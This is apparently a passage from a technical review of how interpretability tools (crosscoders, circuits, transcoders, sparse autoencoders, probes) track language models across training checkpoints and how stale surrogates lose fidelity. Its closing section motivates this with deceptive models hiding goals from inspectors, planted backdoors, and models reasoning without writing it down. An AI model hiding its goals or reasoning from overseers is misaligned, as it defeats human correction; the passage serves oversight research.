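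To measure how features affect tasks, they used integrated gradients with ten points and a crosscoder with 98,304 features on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. They added the crosscoder's reconstruction error back to its output, so the network behaves as it normally would unless a feature is altered. They then ranked the features by their average score over all checkpoints and tested the ranking by ablation.

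In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns emerged first. A feature that marks compound subjects and phrases following the noun emerged next, followed by two features that detect where such a phrase ends. The largest contributor alternated among these last three. Ablating a few dozen top features destroyed performance on the agreement task, and keeping only those features largely restored it. Random sets of the same size had far less effect.

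Indirect object identification (IOI), where the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", was an exception. Removing the top features hurt performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it. Ge and colleagues think the features that distinguish the two names are only part of what the task requires. Attribution patching would probably miss the rest, since it assigns no attribution to features that activate equally on the two prompts it compares.

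The crosscoder may produce some of the shifts from one feature to another. Ge and colleagues found three features for repeated text that were present in separate periods of training, and larger dictionaries split this concept into more such features. The two features for the end of a phrase could be a similar split, although one was more accurate than the other. Ranking features by their average over all checkpoints also favours those that matter for a long time, so the analysis could miss a feature that was crucial only briefly.

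### Relative Indirect Effect

*Crosscoding Through Time*, by Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, compares two or three checkpoints at a time. To choose them, the researchers looked for jumps in accuracy on subject-verb agreement and for changes in the similarity of middle-layer activations between checkpoints. They chose these points in three models with about a billion parameters each:

| Model | Training tokens at the chosen checkpoints |
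| --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

Pythia trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the turn near step 1,000 falls between 1 and 4 billion tokens. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed level.

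The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the change in

m = log p(wrong word) − log p(correct word)

when its coefficient drops to zero. A positive IE means that the feature helps the model choose the correct word. The researchers estimate it with integrated gradients and then compute the Relative Indirect Effect for two checkpoints:

RelIE = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

If the effect is 0.2 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.6 at the later one, RelIE is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the feature matters more at the later one. With three checkpoints, each checkpoint's share is its absolute effect divided by the sum of all three. The next table shows some of these shares for Pythia-1B.

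| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words ending in "-ans", such as "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Detectors for particular words and word endings gave way to detectors for grammatical categories. Many of the 100 features with the largest effects mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered at only one of those points, even though accuracy had stopped rising. OLMo-1B showed a similar shift over a longer period, though some simple features, such as newline detectors, remained important.

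Early in training, BLOOM, a multilingual model, had separate features for the same function in different languages, and later it shared more features across languages. For number agreement, the overlap between languages' ten most important features fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion. Arabic and Hindi shared fewer features, and most of those Hindi shared with other languages detected punctuation and brackets.

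To check the ratio, the researchers ablated the ten most important features for each agreement task, one at a time, and compared the actual effects at the two checkpoints. RelIE's average rank correlation with these results was 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo, compared with 0.787 and 0.843 for a ratio of decoder norms. RelIE's advantage was largest between Pythia's two earliest checkpoints (0.957 against 0.710), but decoder norms did slightly better between 4 and 33 billion tokens in OLMo. Since RelIE estimates the effects of ablation, its high correlation mainly confirms that integrated gradients worked for these features. The lower correlations for decoder norms are more informative, because they show that a feature's presence and its effect can diverge in a real model.

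RelIE discards some useful information. It ignores signs, so a feature whose effect changes from 0.3 to −0.3 gets 0.5, the same as one whose effect never changes. It also ignores size, so doubling both effects doesn't change the ratio. The researchers also set average effects below 0.1 to zero. If they do this before computing the ratio, effects of 0.11 and 0.09 give 0 instead of 0.45, and the feature seems to matter at only one checkpoint.

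The crosscoder also reconstructed later checkpoints less accurately. Using its reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The dictionary could therefore be missing important late features, and an L1 penalty can also cause distortions.

### The same algorithm in different heads

A feature in one layer is only part of a computation. A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, that can carry out a task without the rest of the network. The components are often MLP layers and attention heads. An attention head is a unit within an attention layer that selectively copies information from earlier tokens.

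In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits at every public checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They scored the connections by attribution patching with integrated gradients, then looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all the others carried activations from a corrupted prompt.

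Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training in most models, whatever their size. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name in the IOI task, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "10, 11" lost that function just as another head took it up, and performance stayed stable.

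To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues worked out how Pythia-160M solves the IOI task at the end of training:

1. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from the repeated name.
3. The name movers copy the other name, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated one.

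Once the circuit had formed, the share of the effect that passed through the expected type of head stayed stable for each step. It was mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer.

This is good evidence that an algorithm can persist even when different components take over running it, at least for a simple task. It is weaker evidence of how the algorithm first develops, because the measurements began only after every expected type of head was present. Tigges and colleagues also took the algorithm from the final model, so the measurements could miss another method that the network used earlier and then stopped using.

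*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found more stability among individual neurons. It ranked the neurons in Pythia's agreement circuit and counted how many were needed for the set to be at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for the task. The number fell until about halfway through training, even while performance stayed constant. In several runs of Pythia-410M, the neurons present in the circuit at every checkpoint after step 8,000 made up a median of 85% of the smallest circuit. Two runs instead needed more neurons later in training, and both had sudden spikes in the loss.

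A change in a circuit may also reflect the method used to find it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two attribution methods on the same models and tasks, measuring overlap with the Jaccard index (the number of components two circuits share divided by the number in either). Circuits for the same task overlapped by an average of only 0.23 between the two methods, while circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56 when both came from integrated gradients. Ablating a task's own integrated gradients circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. A set of heads and MLP layers that stays stable during training may therefore be one the model uses for almost every task.

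Li and Subramani also followed OLMo-2-1B through pretraining. Different examples of the same task shared the most components within the first 32 billion tokens, and the shared proportion then declined. But accuracy was around chance for most of training, so the early overlap is not good evidence that the model solved different examples of a task in the same way.

### When attention circuits form in three models

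*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. The paper reports 30 checkpoints in total, but its checkpoint table lists 26. Each test sequence contained two adjacent random tokens, A and B, and later A again. A head counted as an induction head if, at the second A, its attention to the earlier B was at least 50 times its attention to a typical other position.

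Each model had at least three induction heads early in training, at 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 23 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE (its first public checkpoint). Attention sinks, which are heads that attend mainly to the first token regardless of what that token is, became common much later. They made up half of all heads by 300 billion tokens in Pythia, 264 billion in OLMo and 419 billion in OLMoE. In OLMo, their share jumped from 7.4% to 70.3% between two neighbouring checkpoints.

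Xu attributes the smoother rise in OLMoE to its architecture, reasoning that both models were trained on the DCLM dataset. But *Crosscoding Through Time* lists Dolma as the training data for the same OLMo model. If that is correct, the effects of architecture and data can't be separated.

Two-thirds of the final induction heads passed the test within the first 2% of training. Yet the Jaccard index between the first induction circuit and the final one was only 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. A low index can mean that a circuit gained heads or that it replaced them. A circuit of one head that gains two others scores 0.33, and so does a circuit of two heads that replaces one of them. In OLMo the index was low because heads joined the circuit, while Pythia and OLMoE also lost strong early heads.

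Ablation showed that a head may still contribute to accuracy after it loses its induction attention pattern, or it may stop contributing. Three early induction heads in Pythia turned into attention sinks. Removing them when the circuit first formed lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them at the end of training had no noticeable effect. In OLMoE, one head's selectivity for induction fell from 156 times the baseline to about the baseline, yet removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. It had begun to attend to the earlier copy of the current token, which is a step in the same computation. Another OLMoE head attended to the earlier copy throughout training and never passed the induction test, but removing it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

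The heads with the right attention pattern are therefore not the same as the heads the task depends on. The effects were small in absolute terms because final accuracy on the random sequences was only about 4 to 5%, but they were well outside the range for random heads in the same layers. Each model came from a single training run, and different heads would probably change roles in another run.

The step at which a change appears also depends on whether researchers measure attention heads or features. Induction heads appeared in Pythia models by about step 1,000 to 3,000, but most of the induction features that Ge and colleagues found in Pythia-6.9B appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The head measurements track where heads attend, while the feature measurements track what a middle layer represents, so the two need not change together.

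### Attribution graphs from transcoders

An attribution graph traces the effects of features on one another, from the prompt to the output. MLP layers make this difficult because each combines its inputs through thousands of nonlinear neurons. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a sparse approximation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

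z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the input to the MLP layer. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

An SAE reconstructs the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts what the MLP layer will do with it. The direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later layer, at the same token, is then

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i and eⱼ the encoder direction of feature j. If zᵢ = 3, dᵢ = (0.5, 0) and eⱼ = (0.8, 0.6), the dot product is 0.4, and feature i adds 1.2 to the input of feature j. Only the 3 depends on the prompt.

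To build a graph, researchers run the network on a prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation factors. They then replace the MLP layers with transcoders, keep the recorded quantities fixed, and add a correction at each layer for the transcoder's error. The nodes are the tokens, the active features, the errors and the output logits. With attention and normalisation fixed, the direct effects between nodes are linear and can be computed exactly. Finally, researchers remove the weak connections.

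Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used such graphs to study how Qwen-3 models continue "Someone who handles financial records is". In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they increased the activation of features that promote "an". Across the "a/an" prompts, zeroing such features made "an" less likely where it was correct. They compared five model sizes, each with its own transcoders, by labeling features and grouping those with similar meanings. The same approach could work for comparing checkpoints.

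Fixing the attention patterns seriously limits the use of an attribution graph for studying training. The graph can show what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to the token that information came from, and an induction head forms largely through a change in where the head attends.

A graph for a new checkpoint also needs new transcoders. In the example above, the 0.4 comes entirely from the transcoders' weights. If the network trained for another 10,000 steps and the transcoders stayed the same, the connection's strength would still be 0.4, whatever the MLP layers had learned. The activations could change, but the MLP layers' new behaviour would appear in the graph as error corrections, which have no interpretation.

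Training new transcoders takes a lot of computation, especially for cross-layer transcoders. Barez and colleagues explain that each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to its own layer and every later one. An 18-layer network therefore needs 171 decoder matrices instead of 18. Cross-layer transcoders give a simpler graph, according to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), because separate transcoders tend to learn the same feature again at each layer. One would also have to match the new transcoders' features before comparing graphs, as with separate SAEs.

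No published study seems to train new transcoders throughout a pretraining run and build a graph at each checkpoint. The closest work is *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which builds graphs of the difference in computation between a base model and a reasoning model. The intermediate nodes in these graphs are features of the difference, and the base model's MLP layers carry effects between them. A graph of this kind for two neighbouring checkpoints could show what training changed between them and leave out most of the computation they share.

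## How faithful an old surrogate stays when the weights change

Training new transcoders or sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for every checkpoint takes so much computation that people often keep using old ones. Whether this works depends on how the model has changed and what they want to learn from the surrogate.

### Fitting at one checkpoint and testing at another

The basic test is to fit a surrogate at step s and evaluate it on the model at step t. Doing this for every pair of checkpoints fills a square table. In the two-step run, the model's only weight starts at 0, then becomes 2, then 1.5. Suppose the surrogate fitted at each checkpoint copies the weight exactly. The table gives each surrogate's error on an input of 1.

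| Surrogate fitted at | Error at step 0 | Error at step 1 | Error at step 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Step 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Step 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The surrogate from step 0 is off by 2 after one step but only by 1.5 after two, so its error doesn't always grow with age. Real surrogates also have errors on the diagonal, where s = t. The error added by staleness is therefore the difference between an old surrogate's error and a fresh one's on the same model, which are in the same column. Ten checkpoints need ten fits and 100 evaluations, but an evaluation takes far less computation than a fit.

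Four measures can fill the table:

- Output agreement is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the model give the same answer.
- Unexplained variance is Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖², where x̂ is the surrogate's reconstruction of activation x and x̄ is the average activation. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that always predicts the average. It has no upper limit.
- The rise in loss shows how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.
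- Intervention tests change an input or a feature and compare the effect on the surrogate's output with the effect on the model's.

### A bound on agreement

For output agreement, one can often estimate an entry without running the surrogate again. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the old model on 97 of 100 inputs, and the old and new models agree on 92. The surrogate differs from the old model on 3 inputs, and the two models differ on 8. If these are 11 separate inputs, the surrogate differs from the new model on all 11, and they agree on 89. At the other extreme, the 3 inputs are among the 8, and the surrogate happens to give the new model's answer on each. Only 5 disagreements then remain, and the agreement is 95. In general,

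a + b − 1 ≤ agreement with the new model ≤ 1 − |a − b|

where a is the surrogate's agreement with the old model and b is the agreement between the two models, both measured on the same inputs. If there are two possible answers and the disagreements are independent, the expected agreement is 0.97 × 0.92 + 0.03 × 0.08, or 89.5%. This is close to the lower limit.

The bound becomes loose when chained over several updates. After five updates that each change 8% of the answers, it guarantees only 57% agreement, so comparing the first and last models directly is better. The bound also applies only to a surrogate whose answer to a given input stays fixed, such as a kernel surrogate that keeps its old gradients. An SAE takes the model's activations as input, so its output changes whenever they do, and its faithfulness has to be tested directly.

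### Agreement for different reasons

Even perfect agreement between a surrogate and a model doesn't show that they rely on the same features, as in the earlier example of a network that computed 2x₁ and a surrogate that computed x₁ + x₂. Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe the Rashomon effect in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. Leo Breiman introduced the name in 2001 for the common situation in which many models perform almost equally well while relying on different features. Two checkpoints of one model could differ in the same way, and a surrogate of the earlier one would then misidentify the features behind the later one's answers. Changing one input at a time may expose the difference.

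Interventions can mislead too, as Kumar and Ahuja (2025) point out in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, because setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely or may disturb other concepts. It may also produce an activation unlike any the network normally processes, and the network's response to such an activation is weak evidence of how it ordinarily behaves. They prefer to compare the model's outputs for all classes with those of a simple linear surrogate. To test the measure itself, they replace the surrogate's concepts with random ones, which should lower the score. Earlier measures failed this test, partly because they used surrogates complex enough to compensate for poor concepts.

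*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B while keeping every decoder direction close to its random starting value. These SAEs explained as much variance as a fully trained traditional ReLU SAE, and only 6% less than fully trained SAEs of the same types. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the features the model uses, whether the dictionary is new or old.

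### SAEs after fine-tuning

Most of the evidence on old SAEs compares a base model with a fine-tuned version of it. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) took an SAE trained on Mistral-7B and one trained on its chat version, and tested each on both models, using ordinary text and a middle layer.

| Model tested | SAE trained on | Variance explained | Rise in loss | Active features |
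| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Base | 68.1% | 0.12 | 95 |
| Base | Chat | 52.6% | 0.28 | 72 |
| Chat | Base | 60.9% | 0.10 | 126 |
| Chat | Chat | 69.2% | 0.08 | 101 |

On the chat model, the base SAE raised the loss slightly more than the chat SAE did, explained less variance and needed more features. This is a fairer test than comparing the base SAE's results across the two models, where it could seem to have improved because it raised the loss by less on the chat model than on the base model. The chat SAE did much worse on the base model than the base SAE did on the chat model.

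Kissane and colleagues also report loss recovery of about 99% for both SAEs on the chat model. They warn that this score relies on an unrealistic comparison with wiping out the activation. Doing so raised the loss from 1.70 to 10.37, so even a reconstruction that raised it by 0.87 would score 90%.

These results have two important exceptions. The figures exclude unusually large activations, which make up fewer than 1% of the total and occur mostly on opening tokens and line breaks. The SAEs reconstructed these very badly in the other model. The base SAE for the first version of Gemma 2B failed on the chat model even with these outliers excluded. The weights of that base model and its chat version differed by an unusually large amount.

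*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (Kutsyk et al., 2024) found a similar contrast between a mathematics fine-tune of Mistral-7B and a Python fine-tune of Gemma 2B.

| Measure | Mistral, base | Mistral, mathematics | Gemma, base | Gemma, Python |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine similarity to base activations | | 0.96 | | 0.67 |
| Variance explained | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | −10.27 |
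| Rise in loss | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |

A value of −10.27 means that the squared error was more than 11 times the variance. The results for individual features were more mixed. Kutsyk and colleagues correlated each feature's activations in the two models and found an average correlation of 0.96 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About 10% of the Gemma features still had correlations above 0.8, although this may be noise.

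The similarity between old and new activations takes little computation to measure and might give early warning of a failure, but two cases are too few to show that it does. The Gemma model had also been fine-tuned twice, first for chat and then for Python. The test text came from the SAEs' original training data, not from mathematics or code, so the Mistral result may overstate how well an old SAE works when the model is used as intended.

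In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of new text from the effect of new weights. They trained SAEs at three depths in six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Running the base models on chat conversations instead of general text raised the SAEs' unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat models, with the text unchanged, added another 2–3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the text, so changing both at once would have made the effect of fine-tuning look larger than it was. New SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the old ones, even with a quarter as much training data.

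The kind of weight change matters as well as its size. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied an existing SAE to Gemma 3 1B after setting half of the model's weights to zero. Unexplained variance rose from 0.011 to 0.024 with a pruning method called Wanda, and to 0.077 with a method that removed the smallest weights. The second method also reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. The paper recommends reusing SAEs after Wanda pruning. The error after Wanda pruning was still small, but it had more than doubled, and the paper's transfer test doesn't show whether the features kept their meanings.

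### A changed reading of fine-tuned Gemma

When a frozen surrogate gives a different reading, either the model has changed in the way the reading suggests, or the surrogate no longer fits the model. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, favours the first explanation. The study started with an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B (which the paper calls the base), fine-tuned it separately on four tasks, and ran the same held-out examples through it during training. Public SAEs for the starting model then converted the activations into features. For MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity to the starting model at a late layer was as follows.

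| Training examples | Cosine similarity of activations | Cosine similarity of SAE features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0.971 | 0.740 |
| 1,200 | 0.963 | 0.637 |
| 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the last figure. At an early layer, the final values were 0.996 and 0.874. Chopra argues that because the SAE is frozen, any change in its features reflects a real change in the model.

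The activations must have changed, but the SAE's encoder can turn a small change into a much larger one. These SAEs set a feature to zero if its value is below a threshold. Suppose two features have thresholds of 1 and values of 1.02 and 0.98, so only the first is active. If fine-tuning swaps the values, only the second is active. The cosine similarity between the old and new feature values is 0.999 without the thresholds and 0 with them.

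The raw similarity can mislead in the opposite direction. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 differ by 28% of that length, a substantial change. If every activation shares one large component, the cosine stays high however much the rest changes. Neither column of the table directly measures how much the model's processing changed.

Chopra doesn't report how well the frozen SAEs reconstructed the new activations, which would help show whether the SAEs still fit. The detailed findings also need caution. The study reports that 40% of the features disrupted by MultiNLI at the late layer concerned code, but this was 4 features out of 10. It also concludes that safety training acts unusually early in the network, because this training affected 30 features at the early layer and 10 at the late one. But the method takes the ten most affected features for each direction of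 change it flags as unusual, and it flagged three directions at the early layer and one at the late layer. The totals of 30 and 10 therefore reflect only the number of directions flagged.

### Telling a changed model from a poor fit

The most useful control is to refit the surrogate at the new checkpoint and compare it with the frozen one. This is easiest with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations.

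| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays accurate | Stays accurate | Little relevant change |
| Gets worse | Stays accurate | The information is still there, but the old probe no longer fits |
| Gets worse | Gets worse | The information is gone, or the probe can no longer extract it |
| Stays accurate | Improves | The model has added information or made it easier to extract |

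In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used both a frozen probe and a refitted probe on a task where a prompt pairs names with items and then asks which item belongs to one of the names. The two probes' accuracy changed differently during post-training, so either one alone would have given an incomplete picture.

A refitted probe also has a limitation, because it may find information that the model doesn't use in its answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha looked at trials that Pythia-1.4B got wrong, where guessing among the items in the prompt would succeed one time in six. A probe fitted at step 1,000 found the correct item in 75 of 330 such trials (23%), and one fitted at step 143,000 found it in 225 of 272 (83%).

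Refitting an SAE shows how much reconstruction quality the old dictionary has lost, but the new features won't match the old ones. Another control is to add random changes to the old activations, equal in size to the changes from fine-tuning, and measure how much the SAE's features shift. If random changes shift them just as much, the shift is weak evidence of anything specific to fine-tuning. Chopra ran a related test by adding the main directions of the actual change one at a time, but compared them only with one another.

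Galichin and colleagues try to rule out a poor fit by focusing on tokens where the base and chat activations differ clearly, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. On them, they compute

explained ratio = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

using averages over tokens. A ratio below 1 means that the old SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the SAE must capture some of what changed. The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The Jaccard index between the sets of active features in the two models was only 0.1 to 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly makes existing features respond in new situations.

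The ratios only partly support this, because with an error of up to 70% of the squared difference, the fit on these tokens could still be poor. Their case study of how one chat model declines harmful requests is stronger evidence. Interventions changed this behaviour when they were based on features that had become active after fine-tuning, but had much less effect when they were based on features chosen in the same way from the base model. The old dictionary therefore captured a real change in at least one case.

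### Old explanations of a fraud detector

Ozechi (2026) applied the same test to attributions in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, using old explanations on retrained models that detect payment fraud. The models are isolation forests, which flag a transaction as unusual if a few random splits of the data separate it from the rest. The original model was trained on the earliest 60% of the transactions, and the remaining 40% formed four later periods of equal size.

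For each transaction, an explanation ranks 376 variables by importance. Ozechi replaced the top five with their median values and measured the relative change in the model's score. A larger change means that the explanation identified variables with more influence on the model's score.

| Period | Retrained model's own explanation | Old model's explanation | Five random variables | Old divided by own |
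| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.027 | 0.0019 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.0019 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.0019 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.0021 | 0.72 |

The old explanations kept about three quarters of the effect and performed about 14 to 16 times better than random choices. The gap didn't widen over the four periods, and Ozechi describes it as a fixed loss from using an older explanation.

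That gap may have little to do with drift. Isolation forests are random, so even two forests trained on the same data would rank variables somewhat differently. A second forest trained on the original data would show how much of the gap comes from randomness alone. If most of it does, one would expect the gap to be constant. The paper also describes the retraining in two ways, once as using only each period's data and once as using all data up to that period. In Ozechi's tests, the mix of transactions changed but the relation between the variables and fraud did not. If that relation changed, old explanations could do much worse.

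### Repairs

A surrogate that no longer fits must be either refitted or adjusted. Kissane and colleagues compared these options on the chat version of Mistral-7B, this time including the unusually large activations.

| SAE used on the chat model | Training on chat activations | Variance explained | Rise in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old SAE, unchanged | None | 32.2% | 0.14 |
| Old SAE, trained further | 5 million tokens | 65.4% | 0.11 |
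| New SAE | 800 million tokens | 69.4% | 0.08 |

Further training on less than 1% of the data recovered most of the lost variance and half of the extra loss. On the small Qwen1.5 model, 2.5 million tokens cut the rise in loss from 0.70 to 0.39, slightly better than the 0.43 of a new SAE. Further training also keeps each feature's number the same, which is why SAE-Track uses it at every checkpoint. But Kissane and colleagues didn't check whether the features were still interpretable afterward.

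A newly fitted surrogate with better reconstruction isn't always more useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on fine-tuned models had lower reconstruction error and fewer active features than SAEs trained on base models, but were far worse at detecting machine-written text. The two kinds of SAE took activations from different models, so the models may explain part of the difference.

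Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, tested a short further training with a different objective:

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with the original activation and with the reconstruction. The factor α is recalculated for every batch so that the two terms are equal in size. Using this objective for the last 25 million tokens of training cut the rise in loss by 20–50%. Even a tiny correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of this improvement, which suggests that much of the error has a simple common source.

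The language models in these experiments did not change, so the method corrected an ordinary weakness of SAEs and not the effects of an update. Using it to repair a stale SAE could also be risky. Karvonen notes that training on KL alone makes the reconstruction worse, because different activations can lead to similar predictions. An SAE could therefore recover the new model's outputs without recovering its features. Even when training used both the KL and reconstruction terms, results on other SAE tests were mixed. For ReLU SAEs, single features matched known concepts better, but removing features became less effective at correcting a classifier's reliance on a misleading cue.

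Another option is to translate the old surrogate into the new model's activation space. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* (2025) fits a linear map, plus a constant, between the activations of two models and uses it to transfer an SAE's weights. Starting from the translated SAE reduced the compute needed to train an SAE on a larger model by up to 50%. The paper tested models of different sizes, not checkpoints of one run. Checkpoints should usually have more similar activations, which should make the map easier to fit.

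In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed examples, called anchors, and train a probe on those angles. If an update rotates all activations together, an ordinary probe can fail, but the angles stay the same. After an update, one only needs to run the anchors through the new model, with no labels and no map to fit.

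These probes held up better than ordinary ones after model updates. They also worked across independently trained models, keeping at least 85% of their advantage over chance on average. Some results were well below this average. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the probability of ranking a correct option above an incorrect one fell from 89% to 73%, so the probes kept only 58% of their advantage over the 50% expected by chance. Transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained on the new model could still find the property, so a failed transfer doesn't show that the model has lost the information.

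A surrogate can be refreshed on a schedule rather than only after it fails. Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) do this in *MATES*, a method for choosing pretraining data. Their surrogate is a small language model that predicts how much each training example would help the main model at its current stage. They train the main model for one step on each example in a sample and measure the change in loss on a reference task. The surrogate learns from these measurements, then scores the much larger pool of data. After the main model has trained on the selected data for a while, they collect new measurements and update the surrogate. For models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, *MATES* needed roughly half as much computation as random selection to reach a given level of performance. That result supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how accurate the surrogate's predictions remain between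 updates.

A fixed schedule refreshes the surrogate too rarely when the model is changing fast and wastes computation when it is changing slowly. For surrogates that read only the input, the agreement bound can be used instead to decide when to refresh. If the surrogate matched the old model on 97% of inputs and the user needs at least 90%, the surrogate still meets that requirement as long as the old and new models agree on at least 93%. Checking this requires only the two models' outputs on a fixed set of inputs. A change in how the model reaches its outputs could still go unnoticed, so occasional intervention tests are still necessary.

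## Why attribution is followed during training

Keeping attributions and surrogates up to date during training takes a lot of work, which a developer could avoid by inspecting only the finished model. The safety argument for doing it is that the finished model may be the hardest version to inspect. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger used the term "training process transparency" for understanding what happens in a model while it trains, including when and why it might become deceptive. A deceptive model in this sense behaves well in training and testing because that serves some other goal, and it might learn to hide that goal from anyone who inspects its internals. An earlier version could show the tendency forming before the model was able to hide it.

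An attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that no efficient test of the finished model will find. If ordinary training ever produced something similar, only a record of how it formed would reveal it. Whether ordinary training would do this is very uncertain, because the result concerns backdoors that an attacker builds on purpose.

*You Are What You Eat* (Lehalleur et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that networks with equal training performance can work differently inside. Developers shape a model mainly through its data, so they need to know how patterns in the data turn into structure in the model.

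AI companies also have more immediate reasons to follow attribution during training. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain whole networks to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. This includes catching misaligned behaviour as it happens in training, finding its causes, and anticipating how training will shape later models. The team made this change partly because a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

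### Recording every weight change in a small model

An early test of the idea used language models with three layers, trained on Wikipedia text. The researchers recorded how much each training example changed each weight outside the embedding and unembedding. The record took up about 882 gigabytes. At each step they kept only the 1,000 largest changes. They then collected the texts that had caused large changes to a given weight and looked for words that were unusually common in them. Weights from the same neuron repeatedly appeared together, so they grouped the results by neuron. To check a link between a neuron and a word, they set the neuron to zero and counted how often the model's predicted next word changed.

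During training, one neuron changed sharply on texts containing "war". Removing it changed the prediction in 56% of the 232 cases where the model predicted "war" either with the neuron or without it. The neuron's activity on "war" looked no different from that of its neighbours, so the training record contained evidence of a link that activations alone did not show. Other links were weaker. Removing a neuron linked to sports words changed the prediction in only 14% of the cases involving "season".

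The method picked out 46 neurons and found some link to particular words for 23 of them, about 2% of the neurons in the MLP layers. All 23 were in the last layer. The researchers found no way to connect training text to the function of attention heads. A search for unusually large changes would also miss a feature spread over many neurons, since each weight might change only slightly. The rule for choosing words is another weakness, because the researchers set its thresholds to suit the data after several earlier rules returned either very rare words or words like "the". The experiment shows that a training record can link some neurons to some words, but it does not come close to showing how a tendency such as deception would form.

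### The training examples behind attention heads

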